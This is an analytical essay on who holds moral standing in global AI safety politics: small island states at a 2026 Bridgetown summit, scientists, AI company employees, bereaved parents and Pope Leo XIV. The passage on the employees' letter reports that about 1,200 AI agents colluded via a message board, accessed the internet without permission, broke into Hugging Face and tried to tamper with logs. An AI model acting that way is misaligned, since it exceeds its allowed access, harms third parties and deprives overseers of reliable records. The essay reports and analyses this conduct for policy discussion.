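On 23 November 2026, the day after the Antalya climate conference collapsed, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had arrived the day before and spoke about climate and AI in one appearance. According to allAfrica, he said governments had failed to rise to the climate crisis and praised Barbados for "punching above its weight". On AI, he said the world needed Barbados's "leadership and moral voice now more than ever".

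Small island states clearly have a special claim to be heard about rising seas, but their claim is less obvious for AI, which companies build mostly in the United States and China.

### What the summit produced

The UN expected about 150 participants at the summit, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), or more than 250, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. It expected ministers from Norway and Finland, industry leaders, the heads of AI safety institutes, a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts. The United Arab Emirates sent a minister of state, who presented her country's Arabic-language models, according to WAM's *Noura Al Kaabi participates in Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety* (2026). The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group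 of 40 experts, met alongside the summit.

As the organisers had planned, there was no negotiated outcome. The hosts issued a Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the global South (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). Participants also proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. Guterres wants a global fund for such purposes to start with about $3 billion, more than three times what donors have pledged for loss and damage. Berliner Zeitung notes that the declaration names no donors.

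The UN chief mainly asked for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, but his wording varied. In allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), he called on governments to "begin discussions". In Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, he called on them to "develop within the next year" a framework with independent oversight. The second request is more demanding because it requires a result by late 2027, whereas a government could meet the first by attending a meeting.

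The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency rules and independent evaluation of advanced models. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, who helped organise the summit, described it beforehand as "not a treaty" and "not regulation". Countries would use it to build their own safety systems. Guterres's term ends in December, so he won't be in office to pursue it.

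It is therefore too early to ask whether Barbados moved a text towards its demands, since governments have not negotiated one.

### A bill and a switch

Mia Mottley, who had called 2°C of warming a death sentence for her country, made her most specific points about AI in a public conversation with Guterres. When asked, she agreed that the developer of a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, should pay if one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) hacked a bank in Barbados. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and added that the switch had to be "a condition of the sale".

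These were answers to questions, so they are less detailed than the financial plan she took to Glasgow. The first resembles the islands' claim for loss and damage, but has the advantage that computer records might link a break-in to a single company's agent, while nobody can trace a cyclone to a single power station. The company would probably hold many of those records, though, and if a Barbadian court ordered it to pay, a foreign court might have to enforce the order.

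The switch is easier to arrange but does less. Most frontier models run in data centres abroad and customers reach them over the internet, so a government can already stop using one by cancelling its contract. But if its hospitals and tax offices depend on the service, a switch is of little use unless the country has something to fall back on. The switch also would not stop the agent in the first question, because Barbados might not have bought anything from the company whose agent attacked its bank.

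Larger countries lack these protections too. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists "Power to stop" and "Liability and redress" among ten gaps in dealing with AI risks. Mottley had therefore identified problems that a much richer state has yet to solve, which should help her find allies.

### Left out, or in danger

AI had become a common subject of UN speeches by then. Gill said that 135 leaders raised concerns about it during the General Assembly's high-level week in September 2026, compared with three in 2017. The Bahamas, Tonga, the Maldives, Saint Lucia and Belize were among the AOSIS members that discussed it.

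Small states can make two claims about AI. One is that other countries build the technology, collect the benefits and write the rules without them. The other is that AI endangers their survival, as rising seas do.

The claim about exclusion dominated at Bridgetown. According to allAfrica, Mottley complained that small states seldom get to give their views on rules they will have to live with. Xinhua reported that she also said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. One of the summit's roundtables dealt with access, inclusion and languages. Guterres mentioned existential threats, but he attributed the warnings to scientists and pioneers of the technology (Radio Generation's *UN chief warns AI development is outpacing safety regulations*). The title of Barbados Today's *Do they really think Skynet is coming?* (2026) suggests that some Barbadians may have found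 such fears far-fetched. Skynet is the AI that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films.

The complaint about exclusion is well founded. When 28 countries and the European Union issued a declaration on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, Singapore was the only AOSIS member among them. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven prominent international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July 2026, had never before taken part in any discussion on AI.

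But exclusion is a weaker basis than danger for demanding limits on AI. A country that feels left out usually wants more of the technology, and companies are glad to supply it. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety", but also that it needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. He could say both because the complaint about exclusion, read narrowly, is a request to buy AI. The islands also asked for money and technology in the climate talks, but their central demand was for emissions cuts that the large emitters did not want to make.

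The demand to help write the rules is harder to satisfy with a discount. If Mottley's government helped decide what a developer must prove before releasing a model, the developer would lose some freedom. This part of the small states' case most resembles their climate campaign.

### Norway, Finland, France and Britain

Some richer states have asked more directly for control. Norway and Finland launched a call for the control of frontier AI models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes what appears to be the same call in September, when the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission supported it. Those supporters wanted mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international body to oversee it. If the two calls are the same, 11 more states joined in two months. Finnemore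 and Sikkink's tipping point of about a third of all states would be around 64.

France's initiative also includes companies. President Emmanuel Macron told the Bridgetown summit by video that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. The companies' support is useful because they decide when to train and release their models. Macron also argued that companies should have to agree to the call's principles to gain access to markets. A company can sign a voluntary text and later ignore it, but it would have more reason to comply if ignoring it meant losing customers.

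A week after Bridgetown, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out his plan to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. That Friday, King Charles hosted AI companies for the publication of ten principles, including that humans must always be in control. WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* quotes the British researcher Andrew Rogoyski, who said that Britain did not lead the world in AI, "but we are a voice". The king can bring companies together because of royal prestige and Britain's position between the two AI powers, not because he has suffered from the companies' products.

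| Initiative | Backers | Main request |
|---|---|---|
| Norway and Finland's call | 32 states and the European Commission | Control of frontier models, apparently through mandatory testing and perhaps an oversight body |
| Paris Call | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders | Shared security principles, which Macron would make a condition of market access |
| Bridgetown Call | Barbados and the UN as hosts | More investment in the global South's AI capacity |
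| Manchester Compact | Britain, for agreement at the G20 in November 2027 | Human control, openness about risks, independent checks and protection from misuse |

Norway's state investment fund owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including large stakes in Microsoft and in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Strict controls on AI could reduce the value of both stakes. A government that argues against its own financial interest is more believable than one with no investments at risk, although Norway could also hope that safer AI would protect its fund in the long run.

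### Who gets hit first

The bank in Mottley's example was hypothetical, but in June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The British committee's report also mentions agents that "accessed government systems". When Burnham argued for stronger protection, he cited a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which investigators were still examining. So the early victims have included rich countries, which have many computer systems worth entering.

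Australia can speak from experience about an actual intrusion, which gives it some of the standing Simon Kofe had when he spoke from the shore of Tuvalu. But it is a wealthy ally of the United States, and one intrusion doesn't threaten its existence. Its experience would be most useful in a coalition with Barbados, because Australia could show that the danger is real and Barbados could explain what such an intrusion would do to a country with fewer defences.

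Joseph (2026), in *AI no immediate threat to financial system, CBB report finds*, reported early in November that Barbados's own regulators had no measurable evidence that AI posed a systemic risk to the country's financial system, though they wanted closer monitoring of how the industry used it. An outside attack would not necessarily show up in such monitoring, so their finding doesn't make Mottley's worry unreasonable, but it makes it harder to present Barbados as already suffering from AI.

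AI may harm small states the most, even if it harms other states first. In November 2022 hackers disabled the Vanuatu government's computer network for about a month, and officials went back to pen and paper. AI had no known part in it, but the attack showed how little backup capacity a small administration has.

Gill cited a more general World Bank comparison, in which high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six. This is mainly evidence about poverty, and the World Bank classes almost no AOSIS member as low-income. It classes Barbados, the Bahamas and Singapore as high-income.

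A state's moral standing also depends on whether it shares the blame. Small states build no frontier models, but almost no other country does either, so their innocence sets them apart less than it does on climate. A German delegate facing Tuvalu in climate talks represented a country that had burned coal for two centuries, but on AI Germany can claim to be almost as innocent as Tuvalu.

The gravest danger is not specific to small states either. If people lost control of a very powerful AI system, Barbados would not obviously be worse off than Brazil. That gives large countries a selfish reason to act, which they often lacked on sea level rise, but it also means that small states have no more right to be heard than any other country.

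### The search for a single demand

AOSIS went to Copenhagen with a single number, short enough to print on a badge. The Bridgetown summit produced a framework with half a dozen parts, a proposed fund and a plan to share chips, and Mottley had added her bill and her switch. These proposals all address real needs, but a voter could not easily repeat them to a member of parliament.

Human control comes closest to a common slogan. Burnham and the king's principles use it, Norway and Finland's call is about control, and Mottley said that participants at Bridgetown had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Its weakness is that hardly anyone will oppose it. A developer can say that people control its models, and there is no measurement like temperature to test that claim. Governments fought over 1.5°C because anyone could later check whether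 the world had passed it.

Mottley's switch is better in this respect, since a contract either lets the buyer cut off access or does not. It is also a much weaker demand than human control, because it protects a country only from systems it has bought.

Mandatory testing lies somewhere between the two. A rule against releasing a frontier model before an independent body has tested it is short and fairly easy to check. But governments would still have to agree on what counts as passing, and that would be harder to negotiate.

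### Whose consent counts

Companies do not need a small state's permission to train or release an AI model. Guterres complained about this in July when he described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*). Tuvalu can at least object to a text at a climate conference, but there is no comparable negotiation on AI in which its objection would count.

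Small states have votes in the UN General Assembly, but those votes give them little power over companies. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The votes of small states helped to create the panel, and the United States could not stop it despite having the most advanced AI industry. However, the panel can only issue reports. A majority of the Assembly could also ask the World Court what governments must do to prevent AI developers on their territory from causing harm abroad, as it did on climate in a campaign led by Vanuatu, though the court's answer would only be advisory.

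Larger states can withhold a stronger form of consent, which is access to their markets. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority took action against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI withdrew the service from Italy. OpenAI restored it about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and an age check. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company could leave without much loss. Even together, the members of AOSIS have less than 1% of the world's population.

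Developers would therefore be more likely to accept Mottley's condition if the European Union adopted it. A developer that had built a switch for 450 million Europeans could offer it to Barbados at little extra cost. Barbados would have supplied the idea, but the developer would have agreed because of the European market.

A few middle-sized states also control things that AI developers cannot easily replace. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government decides where it may export them. The government has kept those machines out of China under pressure from the United States. This veto gives the Netherlands structural power, which it has so far used for purposes other than making AI safer.

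### Expert backing, and Singapore's different route

Small states can already cite independent experts on the dangers of AI. In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", by itself or in the hands of malicious users, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. Many other scientists and some employees of AI companies have given similar warnings. AOSIS called for a 1.5°C limit on warming before it had this much scientific support.

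The panel also supports the complaint about exclusion. In a brief published the day before the summit, it recommended that countries test AI systems in their own languages. Panel member Vukosi Marivate, of the University of Pretoria, said that models performed much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. They can also be less safe in these languages. A government that tests a model in its own creole might find faults that a laboratory in California missed, which would give it evidence for its complaint.

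Singapore, a member of AOSIS, already influences AI through technical competence more than through any claim to be a victim. In 2022 it released AI Verify, a set of tools for companies to test their AI systems. In 2024 it brought together testers from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in language models, both in English and in their own languages. Singapore and Rwanda also wrote a guide to AI policy for small states.

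In April 2025 Singapore hosted a meeting where researchers from American, Chinese and other institutions worked out a shared list of priorities for AI safety research. Singapore was a convenient host because it has good relations with both the United States and China and enough specialists to follow the discussion. In Gurresø's terms this is intellectual and entrepreneurial leadership, and it didn't depend on anyone feeling guilty about Singapore.

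A list of research priorities does not require a company to do the research, let alone delay a product. Singapore also earns money from data centres and technology firms, so it is unlikely to demand anything that would drive them away. Most AOSIS members could not copy Singapore's approach because they lack the universities, money and civil servants. Using its tests would be easier, if Singapore helped adapt them to local languages.

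### Allies and opponents

Small states have many potential allies on AI, and most can agree without giving up much. A European government with no frontier developer at home, for example, loses little by asking for tests on American and Chinese models. China, India and Brazil were in a similar position in 1995, when they supported targets that applied only to industrialised countries. As the islands found at Kyoto, it is harder to win agreement from the countries that must change their conduct.

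President Trump has dismissed warnings about both climate change and AI. He told the General Assembly in September 2025 that climate change was "the greatest con job ever perpetrated on the world". A year later he played down the risk from AI, and Guterres warned about it in response, according to CNA's *UN chief sounds alarm on AI risk after Trump plays it down* (2026). Trump's administration has told the UN that it rejects international control of AI. Barbados's experience with climate change will not add to its authority with a government that thinks the climate warnings were false.

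Other opponents accept that AI carries risks but want to develop it quickly. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* places the heads of Nvidia and Meta in this camp and calls international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Many poor countries also have a reason to want speed. Guterres has said that AI could compress decades of development into years, so a delay might deprive them of schooling or medical care. This is a better objection than great-power rivalry because delay would harm some of the people Mottley wants to protect. Tests that take a few months would harm them much less than a long halt.

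Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing at Bridgetown. The two governments have set up an AI hotline with each other, in which small states have no part. Their private bargain at Copenhagen in 2009 at least went before the full conference, where Tuvalu could object to it.

Rhetorical entrapment might work better on the companies. American technology executives signed a voluntary code on AI safety at the White House in September, and several have publicly warned about what they are building. Guterres cited these warnings at Bridgetown and said the world had to take them seriously when they came from developers. If a company calls its product dangerous, a small state can ask why it sells that product without a switch. The question is awkward, but the company can answer it by changing its contract without changing its research.

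The next large opportunity will be the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, but no member of AOSIS belongs to the G20. Six African members are represented indirectly through the African Union. Singapore has attended most G20 summits as a guest, and it leads the Global Governance Group, an informal group of 30 small and medium-sized states, including Barbados, that tries to make the G20 listen to countries outside it.

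## Scientists, AI company employees, bereaved families and churches as a moral voice on AI

Small states can do little to restrain AI companies, but they can vote at the UN. Most others who warn about AI have no vote there and no treaty text to object to. Four groups have still drawn wide attention: scientists who helped create the technology, employees of the companies that build it, parents who blame chatbots for a child's death, and religious leaders, above all Pope Leo XIV. Each has a claim to be heard, though not quite the one Tuvalu has in climate negotiations.

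### The scientists

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio did much of the early work on neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Yann LeCun. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, and he shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024. His warnings have the authority of an expert and are also something of a confession, because he is criticising his own life's work. But if he and Bengio are right about the dangers, neither will suffer sooner than anyone else.

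Their demands have changed over time. In March 2023 Bengio signed an open letter asking companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, and no leading company did. In 2025 both men signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. The statement's demand, almost short enough for a slogan, was a ban on developing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. The Center for AI Safety says the statement gathered more than 50,000 signatures.

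In September 2026 they were among the 22 people who wrote a longer and more cautious paper. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what may happen when AI systems do most of the research that produces new AI systems. Better systems would amount to a larger and faster research workforce, which would build still better systems. This could lead to what the paper calls an intelligence explosion, in which years of advances take months or less.

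Whether this happens depends partly on r, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times AI software doubles in efficiency when the total effort put into it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if r is below 1, because new ideas then get harder to find faster than the growing workforce can offset. Estimates from past data put r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI research. If r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of advances at today's pace would take about five weeks.

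Chan and colleagues acknowledge that much could prevent or slow an explosion driven by software alone. The estimates of r rest on limited data and simplified models. One study suggests that such an explosion is impossible if experiments need ever more computing power as the largest models grow, and nobody knows whether they do. There is also no direct evidence on how much slow steps, such as three-month training runs, would delay progress.

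They want governments to find out what is happening inside the companies, develop ways to constrain an explosion, and prepare for its effects. They suggest policymakers consider compulsory reporting, outside evaluation of models before companies use them internally, and the option of pausing particular research in data centres. They also warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow every company except one it favours. The advice is careful but would be hard for a voter to repeat.

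The first of these requests matters more than it may seem to. A threshold of r = 1 is this debate's closest equivalent to a temperature limit. Anyone can measure the temperature, but estimating r well requires figures on how companies divide their research spending. Unless companies are required to report those figures, scientists cannot give governments an estimate that outsiders can check.

It also leaves the scientists less independent than the climate researchers who supported the islands. Some of the paper's most striking evidence comes from the companies, such as Anthropic's report that the share of its research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, helped write the paper, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. The paper lists Dawn Song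 under her university, Berkeley, though she had signed the employees' letter that July as a vice-president at Meta. These contributors' access to the companies makes the paper better informed, but a sceptical government can fairly ask for an independent assessment.

A sceptical government will easily find a scientist who disagrees with the warnings about AI. LeCun has long thought talk of extinction greatly exaggerated, and he doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did. Climate science had dissenters too, but governments set up the IPCC to assess the evidence and approved its summaries line by line, which made the results harder for them to disown. The UN's panel on AI has only just begun its work, so a minister who dislikes Hinton's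 conclusions can still quote LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him.

The warnings of 2023 helped to produce new institutions. Britain held its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November and founded a government institute to test models. The summit's participants commissioned an international scientific report, which Bengio chairs. Like the islands' reserved seats on UN committees, these gave the people who had raised the alarm a recognised role without requiring any company to slow down. Scientists can advise a government that wants to act, but they cannot withhold consent from one that does not.

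### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a three-paragraph statement. They wrote that the companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that there was "a real risk" that capabilities would advance faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the American government to "support an international effort" to create "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development at the frontier.

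The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, counted 1,324 soon afterwards. It is only partly a letter from workers to their bosses, because the signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind, and several of Anthropic's founders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

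A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed an incident that made the subject urgent. About 1,200 of its AI agents were supposed to complete a security test separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead set up a message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They then tried to tamper with the records of their actions.

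Even so, the employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and Fortune (2026) called it "notably careful and slightly vague". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, considers this a strength. The drafters asked only for tools and wrote of pace, so people could sign even if they thought it too early to intervene or disagreed about how bad the danger was.

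Some signatories went further in comments under their own names. Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and said survival required slowing it. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to begin designing a way to coordinate before the government got involved.

Schulman's comment addresses the weakest part of the letter's reasoning. The signatories say that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma. Two companies may both be safer if both slow down, but a company that slows alone loses customers and staff without making the world much safer. So each keeps going whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up in a race that neither wanted.

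An outside authority that binds both companies would solve this dilemma and would also help with competition law, which may forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. But the dilemma gives every company a reason to wait for someone else to act. The companies could have started on verification methods or shared rules for testing, as Schulman suggested, without any of them giving up its lead.

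### Testimony against interest

Courts give extra weight to a statement that damages the person who makes it, because people seldom invent things that will cost them money. The employees' letter seems to be such a statement, much as if an oil company's chief scientist had astonished the negotiators at Kyoto by asking for help in limiting oil production. Many of the employees own shares in their companies, a slower pace would probably make those shares less valuable, and anyone suing the companies can quote the letter against them.

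Employees who warn about AI are accused of profiting from it. They earn high salaries for building the systems they describe as dangerous, and warning that a product may soon improve itself beyond human control also advertises how capable it is. Controls might also hurt rival companies more than their own. Willison discusses the letter alongside a dispute over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Shortly before the letter appeared, Anthropic had called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic also denied that it had ever wanted open-weight models banned.

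An international system with known rules might also be an improvement for the companies, because the government could already hold up their releases at short notice. According to Fortune, export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for several weeks that year, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of one of its own after officials examined it.

None of this shows that the signatories are insincere, and more than a thousand people are unlikely to share one motive. It does suggest weighing their statements by what they gave up to make them, since testimony against one's own interest is only as persuasive as the sacrifice it involves. Hinton gave up his job at Google. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result (OpenAI later let him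 keep his shares). Signing *Pacing the Frontier* involved much less sacrifice, because senior managers had signed it too and it called on the government, rather than the signatories, to act.

The companies could easily endorse it for the same reason. OpenAI told CNN that it agreed developers might need to pace AI and hoped to contribute to work led by the American government (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement". Meta declined to comment, though its chief AI scientist had signed. The American government, which rejects international control of AI, has not given the employees what they asked for.

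The employees lack the innocence that gives islanders moral standing, and the government they asked for support was not a willing ally. But their consent is needed, which is the condition small states most obviously lack, because nobody can train a frontier model without skilled staff. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, and he was back within days. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon after thousands of its employees protested.

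That would be structural power rather than moral authority, and the letter doesn't use it. No signatory promised to stop work if the government did nothing. A threat to do so would probably have attracted far fewer signatures, and those who carried it out might have been replaced by people who worried less.

### Parents before the Senate

On 16 September 2025, three parents testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer had died by suicide at 14 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI. Matthew Raine's son Adam had died at 16 after confiding in ChatGPT. A mother from Texas, appearing as Jane Doe, said that Character.AI's chatbots had encouraged her teenage son to harm himself and turned him against his family. He was alive but needed constant supervision.

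The record of the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025) shows how much the parents' standing resembles the islanders'. They had suffered a terrible loss from a product they had not made, and the causal link was far more direct than the one between a power station and an atoll. Raine, who had read his son Adam's conversations with ChatGPT, told the senators that it had brought up suicide six times as often as Adam had. Garcia had not been allowed to read her son Sewell's last messages because Character.AI claimed them as trade secrets. Doe said the company had argued that a contract her son supposedly accepted at 15 limited its liability to $100.

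Doe wanted independent certification of AI products before children could use them, and the right to sue in open court instead of private arbitration. Raine asked OpenAI and Altman to guarantee that ChatGPT was safe or withdraw GPT-4o, the model his son had used. Expert witnesses supported them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported tests in which Meta's chatbot gave appropriate help in only about one in five conversations containing obvious references to suicide. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association asked Congress to stop chatbots from posing as therapists.

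The parents also had allies who were free to agree with them. Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican, chaired the hearing, and Dick Durbin, the senior Democrat, joked that people would think the seating was a mistake. Durbin said that family tragedies described at earlier hearings had turned "an issue far away" into something that "came close to home". Psychologists have struggled to produce the same effect with maps of the Maldives. These senators had children or grandchildren of about the same age as the witnesses' children, and could probably imagine themselves in the witnesses' place more easily than a climate negotiator can after hearing from Tuvalu.

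### What the families obtained

Companies and legislators have since made some changes. Garcia had campaigned for a California bill on companion chatbots, which the governor signed in October 2025. The law requires operators to have procedures for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. It also lets people sue over violations. On the same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children from using many such chatbots. In Congress, Durbin and Hawley proposed a federal right to sue AI companies for harm.

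Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025. In January 2026 the company and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. OpenAI introduced parental controls two weeks after the hearing. Raine's written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record* (2025), cited a *Washington Post* columnist who said he had got around the controls within minutes.

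OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model Raine wanted withdrawn, from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. There isn't enough evidence to credit him with this. OpenAI had already tried to retire the model in August 2025, a month before he testified, and brought it back because users complained. The Federal Trade Commission also opened its inquiry into seven chatbot providers just before the hearing, as Tech Policy Press (2025) reported. But the families had been suing for almost a year by then, so they may have influenced the commission even without the hearing.

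The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI by 1 December 2026. The parents of Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died at 15, brought one of them. In a statement published by his lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026), Mathias's father said he will never be able to talk to his son again because OpenAI is allowed to talk to children. The State of Florida has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*.

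The cause of these deaths is still disputed. OpenAI has denied responsibility for Adam Raine's death, attributing it at least partly to his "misuse" of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*). Suicide usually has several causes, millions of teenagers use chatbots without coming to harm, and a settlement does not establish what caused a death. Still, the families are better placed to show what caused their loss than a country trying to trace a cyclone to an emitter, because the chatbot's side of the conversation survives word for word.

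This case combined moral authority with structural power. The parents' testimony helped to persuade legislators to give victims legal rights, and those rights can cost a company money whether or not its managers feel ashamed. Durbin, a former trial lawyer, told the hearing that a day in court "gets their attention in a hurry". He also recalled his decades-long campaign against tobacco, during which smoking among schoolchildren fell, by his figures, from 25% to under 5%.

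### Does present harm help a warning about the future?

The families meet most of the five conditions, and the courts give them a place to be heard that no company can take away. But they are asking for safer chatbots, especially for children, and anyone at the Senate hearing could agree with them without believing in an intelligence explosion. People who fear an AI catastrophe disagree about whether such cases strengthen their argument or distract from it.

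The case for helping is that the same habits could cause both kinds of harm. Raine accused OpenAI of squeezing months of safety testing for GPT-4o into a week to beat its competitors, a small example of the race the employees describe. The remedies also overlap. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that the Habib family wants children's access to ChatGPT restricted until someone independent has verified its safety. If that rule covered every frontier model and user, it would resemble the compulsory testing that Norway, Finland and other states have requested.

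However, a legislature has limited time and can satisfy the families without addressing the larger danger. A company could verify every user's age, end romantic role-play and alert parents to a crisis, and still automate its research as fast as it liked. Politicians who have passed a law on AI safety may feel that they have dealt with AI.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three studies with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more throughout. The studies tested whether talk of extinction draws concern away from present harms, not the reverse, and they covered readers rather than legislators. Still, the results suggest that ordinary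 people can become more concerned about one kind of AI risk without becoming less concerned about another.

Campaigners for limits on frontier AI would therefore do best to support the families' demand for independent testing and argue for extending it. Their argument would be weaker if they presented a child's suicide as evidence that AI may destroy humanity. The parents did not say this, and an opponent could reject the inference without disputing what happened to the children.

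### The Pope's call to disarm AI

On 10 May 2025, days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly after Leo XIII, who wrote about workers' rights during the industrial revolution, and that AI posed "new challenges for the defence of human dignity, justice and labour". The Vatican had published a long note on AI, *Antiqua et nova*, that January under Pope Francis. It said that researchers' concern about an "existential risk" deserved serious attention, though in a passage about autonomous weapons.

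Pope Leo's first encyclical, *Magnifica humanitas*, is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. An encyclical is the highest-ranking teaching letter that popes commonly use. Leo signed this one on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII's letter on labour, and presented it at the Vatican ten days later. In it he warns that the AI race could become a new Tower of Babel, concentrating power and reducing people to data (Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026)). At the launch he repeated its central request, that AI "needs to be disarmed". He acknowledged that the phrase was forceful but said the moment required words capable of "awakening consciences" (Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* (2026)).

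A pope leads about 1.4 billion Catholics, sells no AI models and will not face an election. His standing doesn't depend on having been harmed by AI or on technical knowledge. He can also claim to speak for people whom nobody else in the debate represents. Before writing his first encyclical, Pope Leo listened to accounts of algorithms that could deny people health care, work or security because of unjust data. The Church brings "a wisdom concerning the human", according to remarks at the launch reported in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, from the American bishops' news service (USCCB).

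Unlike the other three groups, the Pope also has something close to a state. The Holy See is an observer at the UN, where it can speak but not vote, and it can join treaties. In 2017 it was one of the first three to ratify the treaty banning nuclear weapons. If governments ever negotiated an agreement on AI, his diplomats could take part.

The Pope's demand to disarm AI is memorable but imprecise. Disarming a missile means removing its warhead, which can be checked, but disarming AI could mean banning autonomous weapons, breaking up concentrated power or ending the race between companies and countries. A developer can agree with the phrase while disagreeing with all three. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the presentation of the encyclical and signed the employees' letter two months later. That is evidence of good relations, which the Vatican has cultivated for nearly a decade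 through private talks with technology executives, but it does not show that Anthropic changed anything because of what the Pope wrote.

Leo's encyclical is only a few months old and has had no measurable effect on policy yet. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pope elevates AI ethics to a religious imperative with first encyclical* (2026) compares it to Francis's encyclical on the environment, *Laudato si'* (2015), which is the best guide to what may follow. Nan Li and colleagues (2016) surveyed Americans before and after *Laudato si'* appeared. Those who had heard of it were more politically divided about climate change than those who had not, and conservatives who knew of it considered Francis less credible on the subject. People who follow the news tend to be more partisan anyway, so the encyclical may not have caused the division, but it evidently did not overcome it.

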